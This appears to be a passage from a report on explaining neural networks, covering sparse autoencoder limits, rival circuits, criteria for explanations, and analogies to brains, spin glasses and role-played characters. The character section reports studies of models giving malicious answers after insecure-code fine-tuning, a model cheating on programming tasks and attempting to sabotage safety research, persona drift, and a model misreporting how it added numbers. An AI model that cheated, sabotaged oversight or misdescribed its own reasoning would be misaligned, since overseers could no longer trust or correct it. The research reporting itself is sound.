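Attribution graphs can only be as good as their features, and several groups have tested whether SAE features are better parts than simpler alternatives. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had been on a front page. For each task, they trained probes to read the answer from a language model's activations, some using SAE features and others using the raw activations. They then chose the best probe for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another.

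An SAE probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average final score. This isn't surprising when data are plentiful, because the raw activations contain all the information that the SAE receives. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no benefit on average with few examples, imbalanced classes, or wrong labels, even though a short list of the right concepts should help when data are scarce. When they changed the wording or language of the prompts, the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes.

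SAEs have also done badly at controlling models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) reviews 138 studies, one of which tested how well researchers could make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

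These results show that SAE features are often poor tools, but they could still describe the model correctly. Experiments on untrained networks challenge that possibility more directly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting networks. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers measured how well the labels predicted where the features were active. In many settings, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

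A likely reason is that text consists of many rare items, and a random network can preserve this structure. The features that Heap and colleagues found in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. *SAEBench* (2025) also reports that SAEs from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random one on most tests that use known concepts. SAEs can therefore find things that a model has learned, but a sensible label for a feature isn't evidence that the model learned it.

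Researchers can mislabel features even in arithmetic. Working only from sample texts, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They corrected the label only by checking every sum, and nobody can check every possible input for a feature about refusals.

In the second half of 2026, researchers raised further doubts about how stable the features are. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, altered sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. When they replaced one word with a synonym, about 11 to 18 of the 20 stayed the same on average, depending on the model and the type of feature. When another language model rephrased the sentence, only about 5 to 14 did. The features don't account for all of this instability, because GPT-2's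 predicted next token also changed for 21% of the one-word replacements.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, identified a problem with a common type of SAE that keeps only a fixed number of features. The SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, for example, keep the 16 highest-scoring features out of 32,768. A tiny change can therefore replace one of these features with another. In five public pairs of SAEs, removing one feature changed which features were kept in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, but a standard attribution graph assumes that they stay the same.

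Li corrected the graph by choosing the top features again after each intervention. For one pair, the median error in predicting how the next layer's SAE features would change fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But the corrected features were worse than the uncorrected ones at predicting how the model's choice between singular and plural verbs would change. The features that joined or left the top features implied a bigger change than the model made.

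Both studies used small open models, with at most about 2 billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits directly in a model, without a replacement, do not yet scale to the most advanced systems, so the quality of the replacement matters even more for those systems.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when researchers have identified the right parts, they may find more than one circuit that produces the same behaviour. For example, we could put Networks A and B side by side, add their outputs, and turn a lamp on if the total is at least 0.5.

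| Input | Both halves | A's half alone | B's half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, off | 0, off | 0, off |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 2, on | 1, on | 1, on |
| (1, 1) | 0, off | 0, off | 0, off |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, on | 1, on | 0, off |
| (1, 0.75) | 0.5, on | 0.25, off | 0.25, off |

On the four XOR inputs, either half alone gives the same outputs as the whole network. One researcher could switch off B's half, see no change, and report that the network counts. Another could switch off A's half and report that it compares. Both would have experimental evidence for their claims, even though their circuits share no hidden units.

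In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. In all cases they found that more than one explanation fit. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the interchange tests of causal abstraction. Larger networks have this problem too. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuit that a search finds can change markedly when researchers reword the prompts that define the same behaviour.

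Some of these rival explanations are compatible. For example, "count the switches" and "add the inputs, then subtract 2 if both are on" describe the same hidden units of Network A in different words. But the two halves of the lamp network do compete, because they give different predictions for (0.5, 0.5).

Addition in language models may be a case of either kind. Nikankin's group proposed that models add with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each narrow down the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models use the Clock algorithm, which adds angles on circles. Ameisen and colleagues compare the two accounts and think they largely agree, since a circle that repeats every ten numbers also tracks the last digit. But they also found important features for answers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and these features don't fit the circles.

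### How to compare rival explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria for choosing between explanations. Their example is the disagreement between Chughtai's and Stander's groups about networks that combine reorderings. The paper collects "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, from several philosophical traditions. Three virtues matter most among explanations that meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability.

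Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data that nobody had when it was proposed, whereas accuracy concerns the data it was built to fit. Both halves of the lamp network have perfect accuracy on the XOR inputs. The input (0.5, 0.5) is evidence against B's half and (1, 0.75) is evidence against both, which leaves only an explanation that includes all four hidden units.

Researchers could also discover this without new inputs by testing whether the circuit is complete. A circuit is complete if removing any set of its parts has about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole network. A's half fails because removing all of it on the input (1, 0) turns the lamp off in the circuit but leaves it on in the full network. A circuit should also be minimal, meaning that every part matters in at least some cases. Each of the four hidden units passes this test because it makes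 a difference once we switch off the other half. In larger networks, completeness and minimality often conflict with matching the network's behaviour, so a search can't always satisfy all three.

Simplicity is harder to apply because there are different ways to measure it. Suppose an SAE had a separate feature for each of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. This would explain nothing about addition, but it would be the simplest possible explanation if we counted active features, because only one would be active at a time. Now suppose the SAE had 100 features for pairs of last digits and 20 for the rough size of the answer. Two features would be active for each sum, but the description length would be shorter, because specifying both would take about 11 bits, compared with 13 for one feature out of 10,000. *Evaluating Explanations* treats the right measure of simplicity as an open question,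 but reports that using description length instead of the number of active features helped to stop SAEs from splitting concepts into needlessly narrow features.

The third of these virtues comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. The paper scores an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and calls it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. One idea about the experiments on 36 + 59 is too easy to vary, namely that suppressing one number's last digit makes the model add the other number's last digit to itself. This fits what happened when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", because the model answered 98 and 9 + 9 ends in 8. But suppressing "ends in 9" should then produce 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. Adding an exception for this case would make the idea longer and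 predict nothing new. Ameisen and colleagues rightly put little weight on the pattern, and the evidence for separate paths doesn't depend on it.

The paper argues that circuit explanations are weak at unification and rarely appeal to general laws. Researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and have no principle that predicts which circuits a network will contain. The paper also considers sparse autoencoders open to ad hoc adjustment, because researchers can always add features, and some active features barely affect the output.

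It rates a method called compact proofs most highly. The method uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every input also proves this, but takes 12,769 runs for addition modulo 113. A correct explanation of the mechanism should allow a much shorter proof with nearly as good a guarantee, whereas a false one should not. Researchers can therefore compare explanations numerically, measuring accuracy by the strength of the guarantee and simplicity by the length of the proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

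The framework doesn't settle how to weigh one virtue against another. In the lamp network, an explanation that uses only one half is simpler than one that uses the whole, but it is wrong. Training doesn't guarantee that a network uses the simplest mechanism for its task, so simplicity seems a poor reason to prefer one circuit over another when an experiment could decide between them. Researchers should first test the circuits on new inputs and with new interventions. Simplicity is most useful for choosing between circuits that have passed the same tests.

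### Whether a short explanation exists

Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding. They say that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe the model's mechanisms, even for fairly simple prompts. When a small model completed an acronym, for example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. A graph small enough for a reader to take in at once therefore leaves out much of what contributed to the answer.

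Better tools may not remove this problem. A complete description of a model that has learned a million unrelated facts must be at least long enough to contain those facts. Models also reach the same answer by several paths at once. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. A short account that mentions only the path through Texas is correct but leaves out a real cause of the answer.

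This argument is a strong reason to doubt that a whole model has a short and complete explanation, but a weaker reason to doubt that particular abilities have short ones. The list of facts may be long while the way the model looks them up is simple, like the mechanism in the modular-addition network. Nobody can tell in advance which of a large model's abilities have short explanations.

Another reply is to build models that are easier to explain. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, ordinary training doesn't limit how many features a network packs into its activations, but engineers can choose designs that encourage the network to keep features separate. In the example with three features, the packed arrangement uses two units and five nonzero weights. If a third unit were available, each feature could have its own unit and the layer would need only three nonzero weights, so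 training that penalises nonzero weights would favour this more readable arrangement. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) proposes a sparse model as a controlled testbed for interpretability research.

A sparse model can show what mechanisms a network might learn, and it is useful for testing methods. But a mechanism in a sparse model doesn't explain an ordinary model that behaves the same way, just as Network B doesn't explain Network A. This reply would fully succeed only if people used sparse models in place of ordinary ones. Even then, a sparse model that could reproduce a million facts would have to store them all.

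A more modest reply is to accept partial explanations and judge them by what people can do with them. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs advance our understanding, they should improve performance on a real task where success is hard to fake. This standard is a good guard against explanations that are merely appealing, but it tests usefulness rather than truth. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the account of its mechanism is false. A true account also doesn't have to outperform every simpler tool, since the separate paths for 36 + 59 would be real even if a probe predicted the answer better.

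The value of a partial explanation depends on the claim it has to support. The citation experiment shows that the feature for 6 and 9 affected the predicted year, and no later discovery about the rest of the model will change that. But someone who inspects a model for hidden goals needs to know that nothing important is missing, which a partial graph can't establish. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would very probably miss an important computation of this kind, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

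## Explaining networks by analogy to brains, physical systems and people

People who can't follow a large network's mechanism often compare the network to something they know better. They may say that an image classifier works like the visual cortex, that training resembles a physical system settling into a low-energy state, or that a chatbot is playing a character. The familiar system is the source of the analogy, and the system we want to explain is its target.

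### Likenesses, differences and open questions

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the points of comparison in an analogy into three groups: the positive analogy (known likenesses), the negative analogy (known differences) and the neutral analogy (features of the source that the target may or may not share). *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) gives her example of someone who wonders whether there are people on the Moon.

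| Earth | Moon | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Spherical | Positive |
| Has an atmosphere | Has no atmosphere | Negative |
| Has people | ? | Neutral |

An argument by analogy takes a feature from the neutral group and concludes that the target has it too. Hesse accepted such an argument only if the two systems share some observable properties, the feature is causally connected to those properties in the source, and the systems do not differ in anything essential. The argument that people live on the Moon fails the last condition, because people need air and the Moon has almost none.

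The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) considers these conditions too strict. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity. He suggested that lightning would also share a thirteenth, an attraction to pointed metal rods. His argument was good even though nobody knew of a causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth.

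Paul Bartha replaces Hesse's conditions with two of his own. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature in the source. The connection may be a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so no known difference between source and target can rule it out.

Just counting similarities doesn't show whether an analogy supports a conclusion. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

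### A lamp with two switches

The staircase lamp from the start of this report is an analogy for Network A. Electricians can wire such a lamp with two wires between the switches. Each switch connects to one wire or the other, and current reaches the lamp only when both connect to the same wire. If we number each switch's positions 0 and 1 so that the lamp is off at (0, 0), it is lit at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and off at (1, 1).

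| Lamp | Network A | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Lit at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Outputs 1 | Positive |
| Off at (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Outputs 0 | Positive |
| Switches have two positions | Inputs can be any number | Negative |
| Wiring compares the two positions | Hidden units add the two inputs | Negative |

Someone who knows how the lamp works can predict the network's output for all four binary inputs without seeing its weights. The analogy gives no prediction for the input (0.5, 0.5), because a switch has no halfway position.

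If we use the analogy to make a prediction anyway, the prediction is wrong. The lamp is off whenever the two switches have the same setting, which suggests that the network should output 0 for any two equal inputs, but Network A outputs 1 for (0.5, 0.5). Bartha's conditions explain the error. In the lamp, equal settings are clearly connected to the light being off, because they leave the circuit broken. That connection can't carry over to Network A, which doesn't compare its inputs.

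The same argument gives the right answer for Network B, which does compare its inputs. But we can't tell from the four binary cases which network works more like the lamp. We have to look at the hidden units to find out, and once we have done that, we know the mechanism and don't need the analogy.

### Whether analogies explain or only suggest

The physicist Norman Campbell argued in 1920 that a theory without an analogy is worthless. His main example was the theory that a gas consists of molecules that move like tiny elastic balls in a box. In the first version, the molecules had practically no size, which didn't fit measurements of gas viscosity. Real balls have a diameter, so physicists gave the molecules one too. According to *Models and the Dynamics of Theories* (Abrantes, 2004), Campbell regarded this change as a natural extension of the theory, not as evidence against it, because the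 analogy had suggested it.

Hesse developed the idea further and called the neutral analogy a theory's "growing points". She also rejected the deductive account of explanation, holding that to explain something is to redescribe it metaphorically in the language of another system.

Pierre Duhem, another physicist, thought that mechanical models contributed nothing to the explanation of physical laws, although analogies between mathematical theories could help physicists discover new ones. Hempel agreed that analogies are useful for discovery but inessential to explanation. He compared an electric current in a wire with the flow of a liquid through a pipe:

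voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = rate of flow × a constant

To show that these two laws have the same form, we must already know the law for the current, and that law explains the current without mentioning liquids. The likeness is also limited, since doubling the radius of the pipe increases the flow sixteenfold, while doubling the radius of the wire increases the current only fourfold.

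Abrantes replies that Hempel treats an analogy as only two laws with the same form, whereas Campbell also meant the ideas that a theory calls to mind and that guide its later changes. Hempel's argument works for finished explanations, and Campbell was mostly describing how scientists improve unfinished ones. Most explanations of networks are unfinished, so an analogy could help researchers even if it explains nothing by itself. But an analogy can also mislead them. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms give off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the colours of that light for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation of the colours.

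Páez, who also dismisses causal talk about networks as mere analogy, further objects that an explanation must be true and that analogies do not represent their targets truthfully. He accepts, though, that analogies help people understand complex things.

This objection applies to metaphors such as "Network A is a stair lamp", which is false. It doesn't apply to an exact likeness, such as the true statement that Network A's output follows the same rule as the lamp on the four binary inputs. But Hempel's point does apply to an exact likeness, because any explanation comes from the shared rule, and the lamp is just another example of that rule.

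An analogy becomes another type of explanation when someone establishes what structure the two systems share. If they prove that the same equations govern both, as with a spring and an electrical circuit, the analogy becomes an explanation by general principles. For example, the infinite-width kernel result proves that certain networks train like a linear regression. If they find the shared structure by intervening on the system being explained, it becomes a causal or mechanistic explanation. Until then, the best test of an analogy is whether predictions from its neutral part (the similarities not yet confirmed or ruled out) come true.

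### Brains

Many researchers compare networks with brains, but mostly to learn about brains. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, discuss whether a network that predicts the activity of the visual cortex also explains how the cortex works. To explain a network by its likeness to a brain, we have to reverse the analogy and use what we know about brains to understand the network.

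Researchers have measured impressive similarities between networks and brains. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and his co-workers compared object-recognition networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The last hidden layer of their best network predicted nearly half of the explainable variance (the variation between images that isn't noise) in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. An earlier layer better matched V4, an earlier visual area. The researchers hadn't trained the network on any neural recordings.

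Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo went further in 2019 by using a network to design artificial images that should activate chosen sites in V4 more strongly than any natural image had. When they showed these images to monkeys, many of the sites responded as predicted.

To compute these scores, researchers use linear regression to find the combination of network units that best predicts each recording, so a high score doesn't mean that any single unit behaves like a neuron. Like a successful probe, it shows only that the layer contains the information needed to predict the neuron's response.

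Networks and brains also differ in many known ways. The visual cortex has feedback connections, which many vision networks lack, and networks learn by a procedure that may well be biologically implausible. Even the match between layers and brain areas is uncertain. Colaço and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sexton and Love mapped brain activity onto a network's layers and checked how well the network could then categorise images. Activity from early visual areas supported the network's performance only when mapped to a late layer.

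Colaço and colleagues advise researchers to say which features of a model they attribute to the brain. A researcher might attribute the order of processing stages, for example, but not the number of units or the training method. This amounts to sorting the features into Hesse's groups. People who explain networks by analogy to brains should likewise say which features of the brain they attribute to the network.

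Some predictions about networks based on brains have been much more successful than others. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered around 1960 that cells early in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges and bars at particular angles. By analogy, the first layer of a trained vision network should contain edge detectors, and it usually does.

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wrote a program that described small patches of photographs using as few components at a time as possible. The program had no other task and didn't imitate a brain, but the components it learned looked like edges at various angles. Edge detectors are apparently an efficient way to describe natural images, which would explain why both brains and networks have them. The similarity would then have a common cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do, and the brain wouldn't be needed to explain the network's edge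 detectors.

The second prediction is that a network recognises objects by their shape, as people mostly do. Robert Geirhos and his colleagues tested this in 2019 with pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so only 22% of the time. Geirhos's team then retrained the network on images whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, and the figure rose to 81%. This retraining experiment explains the preference for texture much better than any comparison with brains, because it identifies the training images as a cause.

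A more basic problem is that nobody fully understands the brain either. Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* discusses the complaint that neuroscientists who use networks are "replacing one black box with another". In one of her examples, a network trained to classify sounds predicts activity in the auditory system better than any hand-designed model. Critics say that scientists now have a network they don't understand, in addition to an auditory system they don't understand.

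The complaint is even stronger when the analogy is to the brain. Researchers can read every number in a network, as Thompson notes, but they have no such access to a brain, so an analogy to the brain explains the more accessible system by the less accessible one.

Neuroscience may have little settled knowledge that could help explain networks. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) gives the example of decoding arm movements from the motor cortex. For nearly three decades, scientists did this with a simple formula, in which each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less the further the intended movement is from it. The formula also assumed that the preferred directions are spread evenly, which scientists now think is false. Newer decoders that use networks are more accurate but much harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that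 models of the brain involve a trade-off between prediction and understanding. If she is right, neuroscience is unlikely to provide a simple account of the brain that could be applied to networks.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that she confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps scientists understand the thing it represents. Scientists can learn a great deal about the brain from a complicated network once they have analysed it. The same reply gives limited support to analogies in the other direction. The source can be complicated and only partly understood, as long as somebody has worked out the part that the analogy uses. Hubel and Wiesel had worked out how the brain detects edges, but nobody has worked out how it recognises a cat, so "the network recognises cats as the brain does" gives us almost nothing to test.

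### Spin glasses

A physical system can be a much better source of analogies than the brain, because physicists may have solved its equations exactly. The most ambitious analogy to a physical system is meant to explain why gradient descent finds good weights when it could get stuck at poor ones.

A spin glass is a material whose atoms act as small magnets, with interactions that vary randomly from pair to pair. Some pairs have less energy when they point in the same direction and others when they point in opposite directions, so no arrangement minimizes the energy of every pair. The total energy therefore has a huge number of local minima, which are arrangements whose energy no small change can lower. A neural network's training error can also have many local minima, with its weights corresponding to the magnets and its error to the energy.

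In 2015, Anna Choromanska and her co-workers turned this loose resemblance into mathematics. They started by writing a ReLU network's output as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output:

output = sum over paths of (input value × weights along the path × a),

where a is 1 if every hidden unit on the path is active and 0 if any is not. For Network A on (1, 1), the two paths through the first hidden unit contribute 1 each, and the two through the second contribute −2 each. The second unit's bias contributes (−1)·(−2) = 2, so the total is 0.

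They then assumed that the input values on different paths are random and independent, and that each path is active at random, with the same probability for every path and regardless of the input. They also assumed that the network reuses a smaller set of weights evenly and that the sum of the squares of these weights is fixed. Under these assumptions, the error has the same form as the energy of the spherical spin glass, a well-studied model. Each term in the error is a random number multiplied by as many weights as there are along one path.

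Network A shows how unrealistic the assumption about active paths is. Its first hidden unit is active for three of the four binary inputs and its second for one. If the two units were independent, the second would be active without the first with probability 1/16. This can't happen, because the second unit is active only when both inputs are 1, which also activates the first. Whether a path is active depends entirely on the input, and the network couldn't compute XOR otherwise.

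Physicists and mathematicians had already shown that in a large spherical spin glass, nearly all local minima of the energy lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy, and the number outside the band falls exponentially as the system grows. Choromanska's group therefore expected that training a large network from different starting weights would nearly always end at a similar, low error. To test this, they trained networks with 25 to 500 hidden units many times on small images of handwritten digits. The final errors of the larger networks were lower and closer together, as expected from the analogy.

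The prediction held, but this was weak evidence for the analogy, because other explanations also imply that larger networks train more reliably. The group acknowledged that its assumptions were unrealistic and, in the same year, published an open problem asking how to remove them. Kenji Kawaguchi partly solved it in 2016. He proved that every local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum in deep networks without ReLUs, and his proof didn't assume random paths. For networks with ReLUs, he still needed some of the unrealistic assumptions.

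Later experiments tested a different part of the analogy. In a spin glass, barriers of higher energy separate the minima. In 2018, Felix Draxler and his co-workers trained image classifiers from different starting weights and looked for paths between the solutions. They found paths along which the error hardly rose, so the solutions seemed to belong to one connected region rather than to separate valleys.

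In the same year, Marco Baity-Jesi and his co-workers compared the training of networks with the dynamics of glassy systems. Training slowed down in networks with more parameters than they needed because more and more directions in the loss landscape became flat, and the statistics differed from those of a spin glass. Networks with too few parameters behaved like glasses.

The spin-glass analogy was thus roughly correct about whether large networks get stuck at poor weights, but misleading about the surface on which training takes place. It fails for networks with plenty of parameters, which include most modern ones. It was still productive in Campbell's sense, because it was exact enough for other researchers to prove parts of it under weaker assumptions and refute other parts.

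### Language models as characters

Most people who use a chatbot explain its behaviour as they would a person's, saying, for example, that it apologised because it realised its mistake. Researchers have a more careful version of this analogy. A language model learns to imitate many characters by learning to continue texts by all sorts of people. Later training makes it nearly always play one of them, a helpful assistant. In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defended comparing this to role play, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic developed a similar view called the "persona selection model". On this view, human psychology helps to predict the assistant's behaviour because the assistant resembles a character in a story.

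The character analogy risks fitting every possible behaviour. If a model is polite, we can say it is playing a polite character, and if it turns abusive, we can say it has switched to an abusive one. Hempel criticised a theory of telepathy for this fault. The theory compared minds to islands that look separate but are joined under the sea. The image is easy to grasp, but nobody could use it to predict when telepathy should occur. The character view has to predict behaviour that we couldn't have guessed without it.

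In a 2025 test, Jan Betley and his co-workers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the assistant wrote the same kind of code.

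We would expect this if the model generalises as people do when they judge character. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways, but someone who gives a teacher flawed examples is not. However, the researchers had not expected the malicious answers, so at first the character view explained them only after the fact.

The analogy to people also led to a riskier prediction. If the meaning of an action matters more than the action itself, then telling a model during training that the action is acceptable should stop bad behaviour from spreading. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety research. When they told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most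 of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. We would not expect this result if training simply strengthened whatever the model does.

Human psychology is a worse guide to interpreting a model's statements about itself. In 2025, Pengrui Han and colleagues gave language models personality questionnaires, then tasks measuring behaviour such as risk-taking and giving in to others' opinions. Models trained to follow instructions answered the questionnaires consistently, and the traits they reported were related to one another in ways similar to those seen in people. But their answers did not reliably predict their behaviour in the tasks. Instructing a model to adopt a personality changed its answers as intended but had little consistent effect on its behaviour.

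A similar gap appeared when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and wrongly said it had used the school method of carrying the 1. The character view correctly predicts this explanation, because a person would give the same one, but the explanation doesn't reveal the network's mechanism. People also often misreport how they reached an answer, so the comparison with humans doesn't fail completely, but asking the character is a poor way to study the network.

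The analogy also fails for things a person keeps in mind without saying. Shanahan and his co-authors described a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A person playing fairly would have chosen one object at the start.

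Some researchers have looked for evidence of the character view inside models. In 2025, a group at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning that made it malicious. They found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent.

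In January 2026, Christina Lu and her co-workers reported a related result for three open models. They recorded the models' activations while the models played many roles. The activations varied most along a direction that ran from roles similar to the usual assistant to very different ones. Pushing the activations away from the assistant's end made the models more likely to say they were somebody else. Natural conversations could also shift the activations this way, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this direction reduced the harmful behaviour that resulted from these shifts.

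Comparing the network to a human professional would not have led us to expect this drift. An accountant may become tired or upset in a difficult conversation but doesn't usually take on a new identity. An actor is a better comparison, though an actor normally knows which part to play.

These interventions turn part of the analogy into a causal explanation. By changing the feature, researchers can test whether the fine-tuned model gave a malicious answer because training had strengthened that feature. The truth of this explanation does not depend on comparing models to actors. The word "persona" still suggests more than the experiments established. Researchers chose the label by reading the texts on which the feature was active, and a feature that represented only the way villains talk would have passed the same tests. A human villain might also hide bad intentions from an examiner, but whether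 a model with this feature would do so is part of the neutral analogy and would need a separate experiment.

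## Whether an explanation makes the network understood

People can know the cause of something without understanding why it happens. The philosopher Henk de Regt shows this with an example that Páez borrows. A student may correctly say that the Earth is warming because there is more carbon dioxide in the air, but have no idea what carbon dioxide does there. Similarly, "Network A gave 0 for (1, 1) because its second hidden unit was active" correctly names a cause, but someone could repeat it without being able to say what the network would do with any other input.

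### What people who understand can do

According to de Regt, people understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on a theory they find intelligible. A theory is intelligible to people who can see what follows from it without calculating exactly. The account of Network A as a counter is intelligible in this sense. As the total of the inputs rises from 0, the output rises until the total is 1, then falls back to 0 at a total of 2. Anyone who knows this can tell that (0.4, 0.5) gives a higher output than (0.3, 0.4) without working through the units. Someone who had only the list of weights would have to calculate both outputs to reach the same answer.

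Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is true requires a correct belief about what explains it, together with six abilities. The table applies them to the fact that Network A outputs 0 for (1, 1). The explanation is that the inputs add up to 2, and the second unit subtracts twice the excess over 1.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the one just given |
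| Explain the fact in one's own words | "It adds up the switches, then takes back double anything over 1" |
| Infer the fact from the explanation | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |
| Infer what would follow if the explanation were slightly different | With a total of 1.5, the output is 1.5 − 2·0.5 = 0.5 |
| Find the explanation, given the fact | Point to the excess over 1 |
| Find the explanation of a similar fact | The output for (0, 0) is also 0, but because there was nothing to add |

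The last ability is the hardest to fake, because someone who has only memorised "the second unit cancels the first" will explain (0, 0) incorrectly.

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski equate understanding with the ability to draw correct "what if" inferences. People who understand something can say what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a change they want. Other people can check these answers, whereas the feeling of understanding is often misleading.

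Someone can find out how a network's output would differ for a different input, without understanding anything, by changing the input and running the network again. Beisbart argues that this ability belongs to the person and the computer together, whereas the question is what the person understands. He thinks that people who have used a network long enough to guess its outputs have some grasp of the subject, but that they don't understand why a particular output occurred, because their guesses don't come from an explanation.

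### Understanding the planets and understanding the network

Beisbart combines these accounts. He requires a broadly correct explanation that people accept with good reason and can use. The explanation must also contain no irrelevant information.

He uses the conditions to ask whether networks help people understand the world. Suppose a network correctly forecasts a thunderstorm. Its calculation might contain an explanation of the storm in terms of laws or causes, but the scientists who trained it usually don't know whether it does, so they have no explanation to accept or use.

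In one apparent exception, Lemos and co-workers trained a network on the orbits of the planets. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, and found that the network had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart sums up the case as "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network's connections to stand for forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

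The recovered formula bears on two questions, why the planets move as they do and why the network gives the outputs it does. Suppose somebody trained the same network on a simulated solar system in which gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, and the search recovered that formula. It would help explain the network's outputs just as well, although it would be false of every real planet. To explain the network, a formula has to be true of the network. Even a formula that meets this condition describes only what part of the network computes, not how the weights compute it.

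With that change, Beisbart's conditions also apply to understanding a network. Here is how they apply to two ways of explaining one output of a large network.

| Condition | Derivation from all the weights | Short account in words or a simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| Free of irrelevant information | No, it lists weights that made no difference | Usually |
| Correct | Yes | Perhaps only in part |
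| Accepted | Yes | Often |
| Justified | Yes, if engineers can read the weights | Only if somebody has tested it |
| Usable for inferences | Not without a computer | Yes |

Under Erasmus and colleagues' indefeasibility thesis, the derivation still counts as an explanation, but that doesn't enable anyone to use it. People can use the short account, but it may be wrong. Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation must reflect the processes behind the network's predictions, and a short account can easily fail to reflect them.

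### Simple accounts that are partly false

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this conflict is unavoidable. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes in a passage that Páez quotes, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. She has in mind surrogate models, simpler models that imitate a complicated one.

Rudin's argument doesn't cover every explanation. The short program from the discussion of causes matches Network A on all non-negative inputs. It makes the network unnecessary, as she says, but it isn't wrong. An explanation can also be incomplete without being false, such as one that covers only what A's second unit does. Rudin is right about surrogates for large networks, for which nobody has found a short program that gives all the same outputs.

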